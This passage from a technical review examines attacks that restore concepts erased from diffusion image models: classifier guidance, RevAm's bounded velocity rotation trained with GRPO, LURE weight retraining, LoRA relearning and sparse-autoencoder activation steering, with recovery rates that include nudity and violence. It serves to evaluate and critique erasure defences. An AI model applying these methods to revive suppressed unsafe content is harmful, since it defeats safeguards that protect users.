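Lu and colleagues make the argument formally, using the stochastic differential equation for noisy sampling,

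$$dx=f(x,t)\,dt+\lambda\,dW_t,$$

where $dW_t$ is the random motion of a particle jostled from all sides. They assume that some intermediate latents still draw weak signals of the concept from the erased model. Noise gives a path some chance of reaching those latents, so the concept has a positive probability of appearing.

However, a positive probability can be too small to matter. Gaussian noise gives some chance of reaching any region, even in a model that never learned about churches. The proof sketch also assumes that deterministic sampling never reaches the concept, but the inversion experiments found seeds from which it does. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for retained knowledge comes from the measured rates.

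Failure is harder to interpret. STEREO's 1.1% could mean that the model has lost the concept or that its deflection is too strong for random noise to overcome. The completion experiment somewhat favours the second explanation, since STEREO finished the erased object in 21.2% of cases when the original model ran the first ten steps.

### Using a classifier to choose the direction

In the NeurIPS version of their study, Lu and colleagues replaced blind wandering with classifier guidance. They trained a small classifier $f(z_t,t)$ to estimate the probability that a noisy latent contains the concept. The classifier takes the noise level as an input because a church looks very different to it early and late in sampling. At each step, the probe moves the latent in the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence:

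$$z_t\leftarrow z_t+s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log f(z_t,t).$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the push. The term $\sigma_t$, here the current noise level, makes the push larger in the early steps, before the image's layout is settled. The erased model then denoises the altered latent as usual.

The recognition rates below come from the Paper Notes website's summary of the final paper by Lu and colleagues. The summary's figures for the other probes match those in the preprint.

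| Erasure method | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vectors | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The combined rates for UCE and ESD-x are close to the original model's 78.0% in the completion experiment. According to the summary, the team searched 24 guidance strengths, so repeated attempts also raise these rates.

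The classifier brings in outside knowledge because it learned from examples what a latent containing a church looks like, so its gradient could in principle draw part of the church. The gradient-ascent models offer a rough test of this. Classifier guidance recovered the object from them in only 3.7% of cases, although they still generated other objects about half the time. Classifier guidance therefore seems to achieve little unless the network can turn it into a picture.

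The results for task vectors are harder to explain. After the original model ran ten steps, models erased with task vectors completed the erased object in only 6.1% of cases, yet classifier guidance recovered it in 30.2%. This may be because the classifier keeps correcting the latent throughout sampling, while the original model stops contributing after ten steps. The classifier may also supply more of the object in this case.

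### Rescaling and rotating the velocity

RevAm, which Gao and colleagues released in October 2025, makes a more constrained correction. At each of Flux's 28 steps, a small policy network receives the erased model's velocity $v$ and the step number and outputs two numbers: $\rho$, which changes the velocity's length, and $\phi$, the angle by which to turn it.

In a space with very many dimensions, an angle alone does not fix a direction, so RevAm also needs a plane in which to rotate. It uses the one spanned by the velocity and the guidance signal, which is the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction:

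$$g=v(x_t,c,t)-v(x_t,\varnothing,t).$$

RevAm takes the unit vector $u=v/\|v\|$ along the velocity. It then removes from $g$ the part that already points along $u$, and scales the remainder to length 1:

$$w=g-\langle g,u\rangle\,u,\qquad \hat w=\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The new velocity is

$$v'=\rho\,\|v\|\,\big(\cos\phi\;u+\sin\phi\;\hat w\big).$$

With $\rho=1$ and $\phi=0$ nothing changes.

For a two-dimensional example, let $v=(2,0)$ and $g=(0.5,0.3)$. Then $u=(1,0)$, and removing the first component of $g$ and normalizing gives $\hat w=(0,1)$. Rotating $v$ toward $\hat w$ by $\phi=0.35$ radians, about 20 degrees, gives $(1.88,0.69)$, which still has length 2. Multiplying by $\rho=1.1$ gives $v'=(2.07,0.75)$. The sampler then moves the latent along $v'$ instead of $v$.

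The signal $g$ comes from the erased model, so it need not point towards the concept. If ESD reached its training target exactly and left the null-text prediction unchanged, the signal would be

$$g=-\eta\,\big[v_0(x_t,c,t)-v_0(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the original model's velocity and $\eta$ the erasure strength. This points directly away from the concept, so a negative angle would turn the velocity back towards it. RevAm allows negative angles. An erased model that treats "Van Gogh" as "art" is a different matter, because its signal points towards generic art and neither sign leads clearly to Van Gogh. The angles that the trained policies chose would show whether RevAm mainly reverses the erased signal, but Gao and colleagues report success rates and images instead.

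### Why the changes are small

RevAm keeps $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.25 and limits the rotation $\phi$ to 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) in either direction. Gao and colleagues measured a deflection of 32 degrees at ESD's first step, which is too large for RevAm to reverse fully in one step. Recovery must therefore either build up over several steps or require undoing only part of the deflection.

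The limits matter because each altered latent becomes the network's next input. On a perfectly straight path from noise to picture, multiplying every velocity by 0.85 would leave 15% of the starting noise in the image, unless the network's later predictions compensated. Larger changes would produce latents unlike any the network was trained on.

Rotation also avoids a known problem with strong guidance. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) traced the colour distortions that appear at high guidance scales to latents that grow too long, and argued for rotating instead of extrapolating. In the two-dimensional example, adding multiples of $g$ to $v$ until it had turned by 20 degrees would make the velocity 2.7 times as long, whereas RevAm's rotation keeps its length unchanged. Jin and colleagues were concerned with the length of the latent, not the velocity, so their result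 supports RevAm's design only indirectly.

RevAm's policy supplies 56 bounded numbers over 28 steps, whereas an inverted seed for Stable Diffusion has 16,384. These 56 numbers can encode little of a particular picture of a church, so most of the detail has to come from the erased model. RevAm's successes are therefore better evidence of residual knowledge than accurate reconstruction from a seed, provided that the detector classifies the images correctly.

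### How scores of finished images train the policy

The only feedback on the angle of the denoising direction comes from a scorer that checks whether the finished image contains the concept, since the correct angle at each step is unknown. RevAm learns from these scores using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method widely used to train language models.

For one prompt, the current policy steers three runs, each from new random noise. Its choices of $\rho$ and $\phi$ are themselves partly random, so the runs try different corrections. Several scorers then rate each finished image. With $r_i^k$ for scorer $k$'s rating of image $i$, the image's *advantage* is

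$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_i^k-\mathrm{mean}(r^k)}{\mathrm{std}(r^k)} ,$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the three images in the group. This puts scorers with different scales on an equal footing. Suppose that a classifier gives the images 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, while a vision-language model gives them 2, 2 and 8 out of 10. The advantages are then −1.7, −1.0 and 2.8. Training makes the choices behind the third image more likely and the others less so.

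To limit each update, GRPO compares the new probability of a choice with its old probability. If $q$ is the ratio of the two, the policy maximises the average of

$$\min\big(qA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A_i\big),$$

minus a penalty for moving far from a reference policy. With $\kappa=0.2$, for instance, making a good choice more than 20% likelier brings no further reward in that update. One lucky image therefore can't rewrite the whole policy.

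The feedback is still crude. All 28 steps of a run share one advantage, even if only a few of them helped. Because each run starts from different noise, a good score may also reflect a lucky seed. Since advantages are relative, if three runs all fail with slightly different scores, the highest-scoring one still gets a positive advantage.

Gao and colleagues repeat this for up to 15 rounds (45 images) per prompt and stop early once an attack succeeds. RevAm trains a separate policy from scratch for each prompt, but it never changes the image model's weights. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026), a paper about retraining attacks, therefore treats attacks of this kind as a different threat model.

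### What RevAm recovered

The tests of artistic styles used 50 prompts each for Van Gogh and Picasso. Each pair of numbers below gives the share of images for which the style was the classifier's top prediction, then the share for which it was among the top three.

| Style and erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | RevAm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, AC | 2% / 12% | 24% / 60% | 20% / 62% |
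| Van Gogh, ESD | 0% / 2% | 2% / 24% | 6% / 28% |
| Van Gogh, EraseAnything | 0% / 2% | 8% / 20% | 12% / 32% |
| Picasso, AC | 0% / 18% | 74% / 92% | 68% / 100% |
| Picasso, ESD | 0% / 10% | 34% / 82% | 36% / 92% |
| Picasso, EraseAnything | 0% / 14% | 10% / 62% | 14% / 88% |

With 50 prompts, one image changes a score by two percentage points, so RevAm's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk for Van Gogh is small. By the stricter measure, UnlearnDiffAtk does better against AC for both painters. RevAm's clearest gain is for Picasso against EraseAnything, but only by the top-three measure. The comparison also lacks scores for the original Flux model, so it is hard to tell whether 6% for Van Gogh means that the attack mostly failed or that this classifier seldom recognizes Van Gogh's style even in the original model's images.

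Erased objects were easier to recover. On ten everyday categories, such as cats, cars and towers, a CLIP classifier's accuracy for EraseAnything rose from 25.5% without an attack to 92.9% with UnlearnDiffAtk and 97.4% with RevAm. Against AC, both attacks exceeded 98%. RevAm's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk was wider for less tangible concepts. Against EraseAnything, RevAm reached 77.9% and UnlearnDiffAtk 58.6% for relationships such as "hug" and "on", and 73.7% and 60.2% for abstractions such as "green" and "two".

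Averaged over five erased models, RevAm's success rate was 96% for nudity and 87% for violence, compared with 83% for UnlearnDiffAtk in both cases. Without an attack, the unedited model scored 44% and 66%. An attack that only undid the erasure would probably return a model to roughly those levels, so RevAm must also raise the success rate in another way, whether through its rewards or through repeated attempts. Attacking the unedited model with RevAm raised its scores to 100% and 91%, which are fairer figures to compare with those of the attacked erased models.

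Gao and colleagues also claim better fidelity than earlier attacks. They support this with example images, in which UnlearnDiffAtk's results often look distorted, but not with a measure of image quality such as FID. The claim is plausible because the changes are small and bounded, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

### The tenfold speed-up

RevAm took 2.4 minutes per prompt on one A100 graphics processor, and Gao and colleagues reported more than 30 minutes for UnlearnDiffAtk. RevAm is plausibly faster because it only runs the large image model forwards and trains a tiny policy, while UnlearnDiffAtk has to compute gradients through that model to find better tokens. *ReLAPSe* (2026), which presents a different attack based on reinforcement learning, also lists UnlearnDiffAtk among methods poorly suited to evaluation at scale.

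The factor of ten depends on when each attack stops. In a separate test on real people, RevAm needed an average of 2.4 rounds to pass a set recognition score. If the rounds in the timed test were similar in number and length, each lasted about a minute. An attempt that used all 15 rounds would then take around 15 minutes, which is only about twice as fast as UnlearnDiffAtk. RevAm's advantage would be largest on prompts where it succeeds quickly. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same stopping rule and plot success against time, including waits for scores from hosted models such as GPT-5.

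### When the reward is also the judge

RevAm's rewards combine a specialised classifier with one or two vision-language models. In every category tested, the same named classifier is also used to measure success: NudeNet for nudity, the Q16 classifier for violence, a 129-style classifier for paintings, CLIP for objects and abstractions, and a celebrity classifier for real people. A policy could therefore raise its measured success by producing images that the classifier overrates.

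Two features of the method limit the problem. The policy has only two controls per step, so it can't produce the fine, meaningless patterns that often fool classifiers. The vision-language models also provide a second check, as they are instructed to score an image low unless the concept is clearly visible.

In the test on real people, with only the language model's scores as the reward, the best recognition score within ten rounds averaged 94.1%, against 94.3% for the full method. Training on the classifier's own scores as well therefore barely changed the final result in this test, but it reduced the number of rounds needed to reach the required score from 4.3 to 2.4. Without GRPO, the best score was 77.4%, so learning improved on repeated attempts alone.

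In the same test, changing only the velocity's length achieved 84.3%, and changing only its direction achieved 80.7%. This is surprising if erasure mainly changes the velocity's direction. Changing the length may help for reasons unrelated to erasure, since it alters how far the latent moves at every step.

Nobody has run the equivalent check for styles or objects, where the classifiers differ. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of evaluators could influence what RevAm learns. The overlap also favors RevAm in the comparison with UnlearnDiffAtk, whose token search does not use the detector's scores.

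## Can retraining the denoising targets restore several concepts at once?

*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the erased model itself, so that one new set of weights can generate several recovered concepts from ordinary prompts, whereas RevAm corrects the model's steps from outside. LURE stands for "latent space unblocking for concept reawakening". The name is misleading, because the attack changes the weights of the denoising network and leaves the encoder and decoder, which define the latent space, unchanged. The rules that Pham and colleagues proposed for a fair attack would exclude it. LURE restored four erased objects in a single run, but the kind of training it uses can also teach a model concepts it never learned before.

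### Text, weights and latent as one function

Sun and colleagues treat generation as an implicit function, a relation that ties several quantities together without solving for any one of them. The quantities are the text condition $y_c$, the weights $\theta$ and the latent $z$. An alignment function measures how badly they fit:

$$\mathcal F(y_c,\theta,z)=-\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\big[\log p_\phi(y_c\mid\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y_c))\big].$$

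Here $p_\phi$ is the probability of identifying the text from the predicted noise. When this probability is 0.95, $\mathcal F$ is about 0.05, and when it is 0.1, $\mathcal F$ is 2.3. Erasure changes the weights and raises $\mathcal F$ for the word "church". An attacker can lower it again by changing the text (as prompt attacks do), the latent (as inversion does), or the weights.

For the weights, Sun and colleagues offer a recovery formula. With $\theta_0$ and $z_0$ for the original weights and their best-fitting latent, and $\theta_e$ and $z_e$ for the same things after erasure, the required changes are

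$$\delta_\theta=H_\theta^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal F(\theta_0,z_0)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal F(\theta_e,z_e)\big],\qquad \delta_z=-H_z^{-1}H_{z\theta}\,\delta_\theta .$$

The matrices $H$ are Hessians, which hold the second derivatives of $\mathcal F$ and describe how its slope changes. The second formula gives the shift in the best-fitting latent when the weights change. "Reconstructing the latent space" refers to this shift.

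Both formulas need invertible Hessians. The theorem bases this on the assumption that the network is continuously differentiable in its weights, which doesn't guarantee that second derivatives exist. Even an infinitely differentiable function can have a Hessian that isn't invertible. For a single weight with $\mathcal F(\theta)=\theta^4$, the second derivative, $12\theta^2$, is zero at the minimum, $\theta=0$. Real networks have flat directions too. In cross-attention, for example, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every comparison between queries and keys unchanged.

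The same example shows that the formula is only valid locally. Suppose erasure moved the weight from 0 to 1. The slopes at those points are 0 and 4, and the curvature at 1 is 12, so the formula gives a change of $(0-4)/12=-1/3$, which moves the weight to 2/3 instead of back to 0. The gradients in the formula for $\delta_\theta$ are also taken at two different latents, but the formula treats their whole difference as a result of the change in weights.

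A more basic difficulty is that some change of weights always restores the concept, because one could undo the edit. Weights that produce churches also exist for a network that has never seen one, so the theory can't distinguish remembering a concept from learning it. In practice, LURE uses ordinary gradient descent instead of the formula.

### New targets from three pictures

For each erased concept $c_m$, LURE takes a few example pictures and a prompt $p_m$ and minimises a "semantic re-binding" loss:

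$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{bind}}^m=\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(p_m))\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z_t$ is the latent of an example with noise $\epsilon$ added in the usual way, and $\tau$ is the text encoder. This is the standard diffusion training loss restricted to a handful of pictures. Given a noisy church and the word "church", the network's target is once again the noise that was really there. Concept Inversion minimises the same error, but it adjusts one embedding of 768 numbers, while LURE adjusts the whole denoising network.

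Sun and colleagues trained on three pictures per concept for 1,000 steps, with four pictures in each step and the text encoder frozen. With four concepts, training would use each of the twelve pictures about 330 times.

### Keeping the concepts apart

Retraining on several concepts at once may let one interfere with another. Sun and colleagues call this gradient conflict and measure it by the cosine between the gradients of two concepts' losses. They expect this cosine to lie between 0 and 1, but conflict normally means a negative cosine. For example, the gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0.6,0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. A gradient step on the summed losses, with a small step size $\eta$, lowers each loss by about $1.6\eta$, compared with $\eta$ if each concept trained alone, so the two concepts help each other. If $g_2$ were $(-0.6,0.8)$, the cosine would be −0.6 and each loss would fall by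 only about $0.4\eta$. Once joint training has settled on a compromise that minimizes neither loss, the two gradients cancel and their cosine is −1.

The proposed remedy is a "gradient field orthogonalization" loss. For a pair of concepts it equals

$$\frac{|\langle v_m,v_d\rangle|}{\|v_m\|\,\|v_d\|},\qquad v_m=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y_{c_m}),\quad v_d=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y_{c_d}).$$

The vectors in this loss are noise predictions for the same latent under two prompts, not gradients with respect to the weights. Making the predictions perpendicular doesn't make the gradients perpendicular.

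Suppose a latent has two entries and its true noise is $(0.5,0.5)$. The network predicts $(1,0)$ for "tench" and $(0,1)$ for "parachute". These predictions are perpendicular, so the orthogonality loss is zero, but their errors are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$. If changing the shared weights shifts both predictions equally, training on the two concepts pushes those weights in exactly opposite directions. If both predictions instead equal the true noise, neither has any error, but the orthogonality loss is at its maximum of 1.

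Real predictions differ somewhat between prompts, but they should mostly agree because they all have to identify the same noise. Pushing them towards right angles to each other therefore works against the re-binding loss. The extra term may still help in practice, perhaps by stopping the network from generating the same thing for every prompt, but the stated theory doesn't explain why.

### Four objects in one run

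The main experiment used each of UCE, RECE and SPEED to erase four objects at once, and then retrained each resulting model once. The table gives the share of 500 images per object that an image classifier recognised, before and after LURE. The last row averages the six objects that the erasure was supposed to leave alone.

| Object | Original | UCE: before / after | RECE: before / after | SPEED: before / after |
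|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 95.2% | 0.0% / 92.0% | 0.0% / 79.8% | 0.6% / 95.8% |
| French horn | 100% | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 99.0% | 1.2% / 100% |
| Golf ball | 95.2% | 0.2% / 100% | 0.0% / 85.9% | 42.2% / 99.8% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0% / 95.8% | 0.0% / 81.9% | 1.4% / 99.4% |
| Six preserved objects | 77.3% | 78.7% / 79.6% | 74.6% / 81.1% | 77.9% / 79.2% |

Recovering four objects was harder than recovering two for some erasure methods but not others. When only the springer and the golf ball had been erased, LURE recovered them less often than in the four-object run for UCE (84.8% and 97.4%), but more often for RECE (85.8% and 93.4%) and slightly more often for SPEED (97.0% and 100%). The average rate for the preserved objects stayed about as high, but the rate for gas pumps fell in every case, from 76–79% to 66–70%.

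Image quality mostly returned as well. In a test with the springer, parachute and tench, average FID fell from 252 to 46 for UCE and from 181 to 37 for SPEED. Recovery was less complete for RECE, with FID for parachutes still at 178. For real people, fictional characters and unsafe content, average CLIP similarity between image and prompt rose from 19–25 to within about 1.6 points of the original model's. The pre-attack scores listed for UCE and RECE are identical for all four people, which looks like a copying error, so these baselines may be unreliable.

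UCE, RECE and SPEED calculate their edits directly instead of training the network at length. Sun and colleagues did not report results against ESD, AdvUnlearn or STEREO.

### What the sampling check contributes

After retraining, LURE checks each generated latent with a small classifier trained on real pictures of the concepts, and accepts the sample only if the target is the most probable concept. Sun and colleagues describe this as guidance that keeps sampling near the target and prevents drift. However, the check only accepts or rejects a latent, unlike the kind of classifier guidance that Lu and colleagues tested, which pushes the latent at every step.

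The ablation covers three objects and uses the same classifier accuracy as before.

| Version of LURE | English springer | Parachute | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 9.6% | 69.3% | 13.1% |
| Without "latent space reconstruction" | 91.2% | 77.4% | 38.2% |
| Without the sampling check | 89.6% | 78.2% | 36.2% |
| Complete | 92.0% | 95.8% | 69.6% |

The check makes little difference for springers but nearly doubles the rate of correct images for tench. Filtering alone could produce this increase without improving any image. If 36.2% of all tench images are correct, and correct ones make up 69.6% of those accepted, then the check accepted at most $36.2/69.6=52\%$ of all tench images. Users get a correct tench more reliably, but only by discarding about half the attempts or more. The row without the check better measures what the retrained weights can do, and its tench rate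 is still far below the original model's 79.6%.

Filtering also makes the main results harder to interpret. LURE scored 100% for golf balls and the original model 95.2%, but the original and erased models had no such filter, so the gap doesn't mean that retraining improved on the original. If the filter also screened images of preserved objects, it could hide some loss in the model's ability to generate them.

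The value of the orthogonality loss is harder to judge, because Sun and colleagues do not define the version "without latent space reconstruction". That version must include some retraining, since it still generates springers, and it probably lacks only the orthogonality loss. If so, the check alone raised the share of springers from 9.6% to 91.2%. A filter could achieve this only by rejecting about nine in ten images.

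### Retraining as a test of erasure

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, had already used retraining to ask whether erasure is reversible. They erased ten objects with ESD and UCE, one at a time, and tried two simple ways of bringing them back. DreamBooth, a popular personalisation method, ties a rare made-up word to a few pictures, and also trains on generic pictures so that the model doesn't forget everything else. Their other method reverses ESD. It trains the network towards

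$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)+\gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big],$$

where $c$ might be "a photo of a church", $c^*$ is a broader prompt such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. These are the average recognition rates:

| Erasure method | Original | Erased | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
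| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Averages hide a lot here. Reversed ESD brought the tench back to 72.0% after ESD but to only 4.5% after UCE.

The paper is ambiguous about which model supplies $\epsilon_\theta$ in the first method's target, and this affects what the method's success shows. The notation suggests the original model, while the discussion refers to signals within the erased one. The results fit the original model better, because in a model erased with ESD the bracketed difference should point away from churches, and adding it would strengthen the erasure. But if the original model supplies the targets, they contain information about what a church looks like at every step, so success is weak evidence about what the erased model had kept.

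DreamBooth has a similar problem, since people use it to add subjects a model has never seen, such as their own dog. Liu and Zhang note a paradox in developing erasure alongside tools that can put any concept back. They still conclude that erasure leaves the underlying representations largely intact, but these experiments alone can't establish that.

Some of the measurements are also unreliable. DreamBooth took about 245 seconds and reversed ESD about 369 seconds on one graphics card, but the team timed both on the cassette player, which the unedited model drew recognisably in only 6.75% of images. LURE's tables give 70.6% for the same object and base model, so accuracies from the two papers aren't comparable. For Caravaggio's style, DreamBooth raised the similarity score to 0.97, while the original model's images scored 0.23. Overfitting to the training pictures or a change in how the score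 was computed seems more likely than restoration beyond the original, which is how Liu and Zhang interpret such scores.

### When fast relearning is evidence of memory

A model that still has most of a concept should need less training to draw it again. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) tests this with MemoRa, which uses inversion and interpolation to turn a few pictures into a larger training set, then trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the existing weights fixed. MemoRa restored 72% of the lost accuracy for churches after erasure with ESD, but 18% after AdvUnlearn. For parachutes, the figures were 81% and 4%. The paper calls quick recovery "short-term forgetting" and slow recovery "long-term forgetting", and suggests that AdvUnlearn had overwritten the concept.

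A later experiment showed the same contrast. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes LoRA training on Van Gogh images, with one image per step. After 100 steps, a detector found his style in 81.5% to 98.5% of images from models erased with ESD, UCE and two other methods, but in only 27.5% of images from the model erased with AdvUnlearn.

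But AdvUnlearn's preferred version edits the text encoder, not the denoising network, so the network can probably still draw churches. Relearning is more likely slow because the altered encoder gives the network unfamiliar input, which an adapter inside the network has to learn to interpret.

The location of the edit also seems to matter for ESD. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), fine-tuning revived Van Gogh's style after ESD-u but not after ESD-x. The proposed reason is that ordinary fine-tuning mostly updates the weights that ESD-u had changed. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how directly the new training changes the edited weights. By the completion test, however, ESD-x had kept more of the concepts it was meant to erase than ESD-u had.

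Even fast relearning means little without knowing how fast a model would learn the concept for the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the nineteenth century, measured what he called savings, the reduction in effort when someone relearns forgotten material. For a network, one can write

$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{never knew}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy. If an erased model relearns churches in 100 steps and a comparable model that never knew them needs 400, the savings are 75%. If the other model needs only 110, there is hardly any sign of memory, although 100 steps looked impressively fast.

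*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with speech-recognition models. The team trained models on one language, switched them to another until the first was lost, and then retrained them on the first. The models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had known only French needed to learn it. That gap might just reflect the benefit of having learned two languages, so the team also compared them with models that had switched from English to French, and they still needed 12.8% fewer steps. The difference is real but modest, and most of the speed came from general knowledge of speech.

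*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) retrained image classifiers on five pictures of a forgotten class. In seven of ten runs, models that had never seen the class reached 90% accuracy on it after 44 to 48 passes through the pictures. Models unlearned with SSD needed 25 to 35 passes. Those unlearned with SCRUB needed only four or five, but by then their accuracy on all the other classes had fallen to zero. A model that assigns every image to the forgotten class can reach high accuracy on that class quickly, so the comparison has to include retained abilities.

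For image generators, the closest experiment is in *UNO* (2025), which compares unlearned models with ones retrained from scratch without the forgotten class. After 50 updates on 20 examples, every unlearned model trained on CelebA, a set of face photographs, produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained model did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of it than the retrained model did.

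The models may have kept some trace of the digit despite the MNIST result. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that relearned most deleted rules of an artificial grammar much faster than untrained networks learned them, but relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly because training first had to undo the suppression. Positive savings are therefore good evidence of memory, while zero or negative savings are ambiguous. The advantage disappeared after much longer fine-tuning, which suggests that the traces can fade.

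*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures relearning speed by adding up the excess error at every step of retraining instead of counting steps to a threshold. A model whose excess error runs 4, 2, 1, 0 scores 7, and one that relearns more slowly, with errors of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, scores 10. On Stable Diffusion, the paper's modified versions of ESD and another method, SalUn, mostly produced less nudity than the unmodified ones but relearned it slightly faster, with scores 1% to 5% lower. Suppressing a concept more strongly therefore doesn't guarantee slower relearning. The sum also depends on how large the error is at the start, so a badly damaged model could score high for that reason alone.

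None of the retraining attacks on Stable Diffusion described here includes a comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept. *UNO* omits this comparison for ImageNet because training a model from scratch takes too much compute. A control that needs less compute would apply the same erasure method to the made-up name of an invented object, run LURE on three pictures of that object, and record accuracy throughout training instead of only after 1,000 steps. The invented object would have to be about as hard to draw as the erased one. LURE's existing results weakly suggest that the model retained some of the erased concept, since 500 springers generated after training on three pictures had an FID of 33, and near-copies of three pictures would probably score much worse. But the model could still generate many other breeds of dog, which would help it learn a new one.

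Fine-tuning on pictures that don't show the erased concept avoids much of the difficulty, because such pictures can't teach the model what the concept looks like. In an example from *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), automobiles erased with MACE reappeared after fine-tuning when the prompt asked for an airplane. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) also found that concepts can return when users adapt an erased model to other tasks, and proposes that evaluations measure how long an erasure persists. If the fine-tuning pictures contain no automobiles, even in the background, the return of automobiles is stronger evidence that the model still holds knowledge of the erased concept than anything LURE recovers using pictures of the concept itself.

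## Can changing internal activations restore an erased concept?

Retraining restores a concept by changing the model's weights. An auditor can instead leave the weights and prompt unchanged and alter the activations, the values that pass between the network's layers while an image forms. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-Audit, which adds one fixed direction to an erased model's activations throughout sampling. This restored most of the tested objects but few of the artistic styles. But the direction comes from the original model, so it may supply part of what the erased model lacks.

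### Steering with a dense direction

Each block of layers in Stable Diffusion outputs a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. In the blocks that *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) studies, the grid is 16 by 16 and each vector has 1,280 entries. A *steering vector* is a constant vector added to every position of the grid during generation.

One way to find a steering vector is to compare prompts. *SHIFT* (2026) uses pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style" and averages the differences between their activations. The resulting vector is called dense because nearly every entry is nonzero. It contains the style, but also anything else that tended to differ between the two sets of images.

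Picking out the activation entries that belong to one concept doesn't work well, because networks pack several features into the same space. A single entry might rise for whiskers, brick walls and grass. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes this overlap, known as *superposition*.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, called the dictionary. Its encoder scores every feature, keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from what is left:

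$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_dz+b_d .$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ holds the feature scores, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ and uses no feature labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends keeping only the $K$ highest scores because this fixes the number of active features. Older versions limited that number with a penalty that also shrank the scores.

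Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: brick $(1,0)$, grass $(0,1)$ and whiskers $(0.8,0.6)$. The activation $(1.6,1.2)$ could be 1.6 of brick plus 1.2 of grass, or 2 of whiskers. If the encoder scores each feature by its overlap with the activation, brick gets 1.6, grass 1.2 and whiskers 2.0. With $K=1$, the encoder keeps only the highest-scoring feature, whiskers, and the decoder returns $2\times(0.8,0.6)=(1.6,1.2)$, the original activation. Shi and colleagues use $K=32$ and a dictionary with four times as many features as the activation has entries, so an activation of 1,280 entries becomes at most 32 active features out of 5,120.

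Cywiński and Deja trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion. To erase a concept, they found the features most specific to it and multiplied them by a negative number during generation. An average of 1.9 features per object was enough to classify images accurately at most steps. The features for butterflies were active on the butterfly whatever the picture's style.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that sparse autoencoder features locate objects reliably, but strong steering with them pushed activations outside their normal range and left severe visual artifacts. SAE-Audit uses these features to restore an erased concept rather than remove one.

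### Building a direction from cat and dog prompts

SAE-Audit starts from matched prompts, such as "a cat in heavy rain on an empty street" and the same sentence with "dog". Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other cancels much of what the rain and the street contribute. Each concept has 200 cases: five kinds of scene, four prompt pairs per kind, and ten seeds per pair. A case counts only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt and none for the dog prompt, and the erased model draws no cat. Three kinds of scene are used to compute the direction, a fourth to set its strength, and the fifth to test it on new scenes with the same seeds.

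The next step picks three of the network's 38 usable blocks. Let $\delta$ be the original model's average activation for a cat prompt minus that for its dog prompt, and $\bar h^-$ the average activation for the dog prompt. Shi and colleagues rank the blocks in two ways:

$$\text{contrast}=\frac{\|\mathbb E[\delta]\|}{\|\mathrm{Std}[\delta]\|},\qquad \text{rel}=\frac{\|\mathbb E[\delta]\|}{\mathbb E\|\bar h^-\|}.$$

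The contrast rule favours blocks where the difference between cat and dog is consistent across scenes, while the rel rule favours blocks where that difference is large compared with ordinary activity. The team ran the whole audit once under each rule.

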